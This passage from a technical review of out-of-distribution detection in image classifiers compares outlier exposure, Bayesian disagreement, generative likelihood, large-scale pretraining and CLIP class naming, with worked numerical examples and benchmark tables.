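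Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a second problem with outlier exposure. It was the best method on the usual small tests, with networks trained on CIFAR-10, and came close to perfect detection of images from other datasets. But it did poorly on a much larger test based on ImageNet, where the maximum logit still did well.

Their explanation is that the small tests made the task too easy. The training outliers overlapped with the test's unknown images when compared by the distance between their features, so the classifier had already seen images much like the ones it had to reject. Collecting outliers that represent everything else is much harder when the known classes are as varied as ImageNet's. The explanation fits Li and colleagues' result with handwritten digits. The large test also has a weakness, because many images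 in its unknown classes, which Vaze and colleagues had selected, contain known objects.

Adding a "none of these" label is a more direct remedy, and Li and colleagues consider it the most natural one, because the classifier can then give the right answer. But it also needs example images, and when they tested it with cups and skyscrapers as the examples, it failed in the same way. The method makes most sense when engineers know what kind of unknown object to expect. That might be true of a food-sorting machine that sometimes receives stones and bits of plastic, but a self-driving car can encounter something different each time.

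Adding many *named* classes avoids having to represent every unknown object with a single label, and it improved detection in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment.

### Measuring disagreement between plausible classifiers

Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training images. Bayesian methods keep many plausible settings instead of one, and measure how much the classifiers disagree. Ensembles do roughly this with a handful of networks. Researchers hope that plausible classifiers will agree about cats and dogs, because the training images determine how to classify them, and disagree about airplanes, because the training images leave that open.

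The method splits the uncertainty about a label into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{each classifier's own doubt}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly, and a bar marks an average over the plausible classifiers. Researchers call the two parts *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty.

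Suppose two classifiers each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 for a blurry animal. For an airplane, one gives "cat" 0.9 and the other gives "dog" 0.9. The average probabilities are 0.5 in both cases, so ordinary confidence is the same for both images, as is the total entropy of 0.69. For the blurry animal, all of the entropy comes from uncertainty within each classifier. For the airplane, 0.33 comes from uncertainty within each classifier and 0.37 from disagreement between them, so a detector based on disagreement would flag only the airplane.

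Li and colleagues object that this disagreement measures how little training data there is. With more photographs of cats and dogs, fewer settings of the weights remain plausible. With unlimited photographs, only one might remain, and then there would be no disagreement about anything, including airplanes, even though unknown objects would be just as common as before.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Bayesian final layer on fixed features from a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, it got worse at detecting novel images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

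The experiment is a favourable case for the argument because a single final layer has relatively few weights, and enough data will determine them. In a full network, many settings of the weights might label every possible cat and dog identically but disagree about airplanes, so no number of cat and dog photographs would rule any of them out. The experiment doesn't address whether practical Bayesian methods find such settings. Even where the argument applies, more data only brings a Bayesian classifier down to the level of an ordinary one, not below it.

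### Estimating the probability of an image

Generative models can rate house numbers as more probable than the pictures they were trained on, and Li and colleagues' example with two bell curves showed that even exact probabilities can be the wrong score. Bayes' rule explains why:

$$\frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} \times \frac{P(\text{unknown})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

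A generative model of familiar images supplies only $p(x \mid \text{familiar})$, which isn't enough to determine this ratio.

Li and colleagues give another example, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Suppose half the familiar pictures show dogs and half show cats, with all breeds of each equally common. Each dog breed then makes up 0.05% of the pictures and each cat breed 5%. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would rate any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat, although both are completely familiar. To detect other animals, it would be better to ignore breed and model only the two kinds of animal. Someone has to decide which differences to ignore, and the right choice depends on what counts as unknown.

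Another proposal is to check whether an image is *typical* instead of probable. If we draw a list of 10,000 independent numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its length (the square root of the sum of squares) will almost always be close to 100. A list of 10,000 zeros is the most probable list, but its length is 0, so it is very untypical by that measure. It is typical by its average, though, because the average of a randomly drawn list is nearly always close to 0. Whether an image counts as typical therefore also depends on what we choose to measure.

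Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a recent generative model trained on ImageNet to remove noise from images. They used its training loss as the score, so the worse it restored an image, the more likely the image was judged to be novel. This score detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model often restored textures accurately without having trained on them, presumably because removing noise from a woven surface is similar to removing it from the surfaces in ordinary photographs. Other generative models, or other ways of using them, may do better.

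### Larger networks and broader pretraining

Training on more varied images can teach a network features that are not needed to distinguish a small set of classes. If a network fails to detect unknown objects because none of its features respond to them, broader pretraining should help more than any new loss function.

Recognition of novelty does improve. The table gives the FPR95 of ordinary confidence for five of the networks that Li and colleagues tested, with ImageNet's classes as the known ones. ImageNet-OOD is the hand-checked set of photographs in ImageNet's style.

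| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 55% |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained with CLIP | 69% | 54% |
| ViT-G/14, pretrained with DINOv2 | 56% | 48% |

The improvement is large, but even the last network, a very large transformer pretrained on images from across the internet, accepts more than half of the unknown objects in ImageNet-OOD as familiar. An oracle trained on examples of the unknown images did much better using the same network's features, but its error (1 minus AUROC) was still over 5%. Li and colleagues attribute this remaining error to features that don't distinguish familiar images from unknown ones, and found that it shrinks very slowly as networks grow. A more flexible oracle might have had a lower error.

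The larger problem for practical detectors was the gap between the oracle and the best of six ordinary scores. This gap persisted at every size, but choosing the most useful features for each set of unknown images closed much of it. Adding confidence to the Mahalanobis score, to use both logits and features, improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

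Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks of nine designs with six kinds of pretraining. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were generally better at detecting novel images by MSP, as Vaze and colleagues had found. Above about 75% accuracy, however, networks with similar accuracy differed much more in detection, depending on what they had seen in pretraining.

These results are compatible with those of Krumpl and colleagues. When designs and pretraining vary, a more accurate network often has richer features, which help it both classify known objects and detect unknown ones. When the design and training images are fixed, extra accuracy must come from the training recipe, and some recipes make the scores of known and unknown objects more alike. An engineer can reasonably expect a large pretrained network to detect more unknown objects than a small network, but not that a new recipe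 will do the same because it adds four points of accuracy to the same network.

Part of the benefit of pretraining may come from earlier exposure to the "unknown" classes. The best networks in the comparison had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Their AUROC rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed. This is encouraging if the unknown objects resemble the pretraining images, but it doesn't show how the network would respond to objects absent from both stages of training.

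### Naming unknown classes in words

Vision-language models such as CLIP can be given a new class without any example images. CLIP turns pictures and pieces of text into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's list with the list for each class name, multiplies the similarities by about 100, and applies softmax.

Suppose CLIP gives a picture of an airplane a similarity of 0.20 to "cat" and 0.18 to "dog". If these are the only two names, it labels the picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.88. If we add "airplane", with a similarity of 0.28, the probability of "cat" falls to about 0.0003. The first confidence was high because it was calculated from only "cat" and "dog", although the picture was more similar to "airplane" than to either.

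This removes the need to collect outliers, but someone still has to think of the right names. A list that includes "airplane" may not help with a drone. Even with thousands of names, classes similar to the known ones would remain difficult if CLIP doesn't separate them well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who used CLIP to sort their test images by similarity, caution that it may be less reliable for fine distinctions, such as types of aircraft or species of flower, and for industrial defects, such as a scratch on a familiar part. Unknown objects of this kind are also among the hardest for ordinary classifiers.

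Pretraining with CLIP doesn't guarantee better detection if the finished classifier can only choose between the known classes. On Textures, a ViT-B/16 pretrained with CLIP had an FPR95 of 66% using ordinary confidence, against 59% for a ViT-B/16 without CLIP pretraining. The larger CLIP network in the table did better, at 54%. These figures don't show whether naming unknown classes helps, because the score used only ImageNet's labels. The Waterbirds results don't show this either, because MCM used only the names of the known classes.

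### Ignoring a change or detecting it

Much of a classifier's design is meant to make it ignore changes in appearance. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so moving a cat across the picture makes little difference to the output. Engineers also crop, recolour and distort the training images while keeping their labels, to train the network to ignore these changes. Li and colleagues point out that using the same network's output to detect such changes conflicts with this design. If training succeeds completely, a cat in fog produces the same output as a cat in sunshine, so the output can't be used to detect the fog.

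This should also make unknown *classes* harder to detect, although that is less obvious. Suppose a detector rejects any image whose features are more than 1.5 from the nearest class average. The table gives the distances for a cartoon of a cat and a photograph of a fox in three networks whose only classes are cats and dogs.

| Network | Cartoon cat | Fox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds strongly to style | 4 | 2 | Rejects both |
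| Responds a quarter as much to style | 1 | 2 | Rejects only the fox |
| Responds a quarter as much to everything | 1 | 0.5 | Accepts both |

Learning to ignore style helps the second network, which now handles both images correctly. The third network has also learned to ignore the differences between a fox and a dog. This can happen when the changes made to training images resemble the differences between classes. For example, if engineers randomly recolour images of dogs so that the classifier will recognise them in any light, it may stop using colour to tell foxes from dogs.

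Outlier exposure can cause the opposite problem, producing a network that, like the first, rejects cartoon cats along with foxes. Any test that rewards detecting a change in appearance will penalise a network that is robust to that change. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure called Outlier-Aware Accuracy to account for this conflict.

Neural collapse, in which all the training images of a class produce nearly the same features, may involve a similar trade-off. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments in which Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training. Stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the networks generalise less well to OOD images. Collapse may make unusual images stand out more clearly, but it may also remove variation that the network needs to recognise known objects in new forms.

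Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide whether they want a classifier to label an unfamiliar image or raise an alarm. For a scan from a new hospital or a noisy photograph, engineers would usually prefer a correct label. That makes sense when the label is correct, but an alarm would have been more useful from some of the tumour detectors that Miller and colleagues tested, which did no better than chance at a new hospital.

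The aims of ignoring changes in style and detecting them conflict most when both tasks use the same features. Kazanskii and Kasianov used a separate network as a monitor to measure how close an image was to the training images, so the classifier could have learned to ignore style without affecting the monitor. But the monitor could barely distinguish ImageNet-V2 photographs from ImageNet ones, although classifiers are less accurate on ImageNet-V2. A monitor can therefore miss a change that reduces a classifier's accuracy, and a very sensitive one would also flag changes that the classifier handles well.
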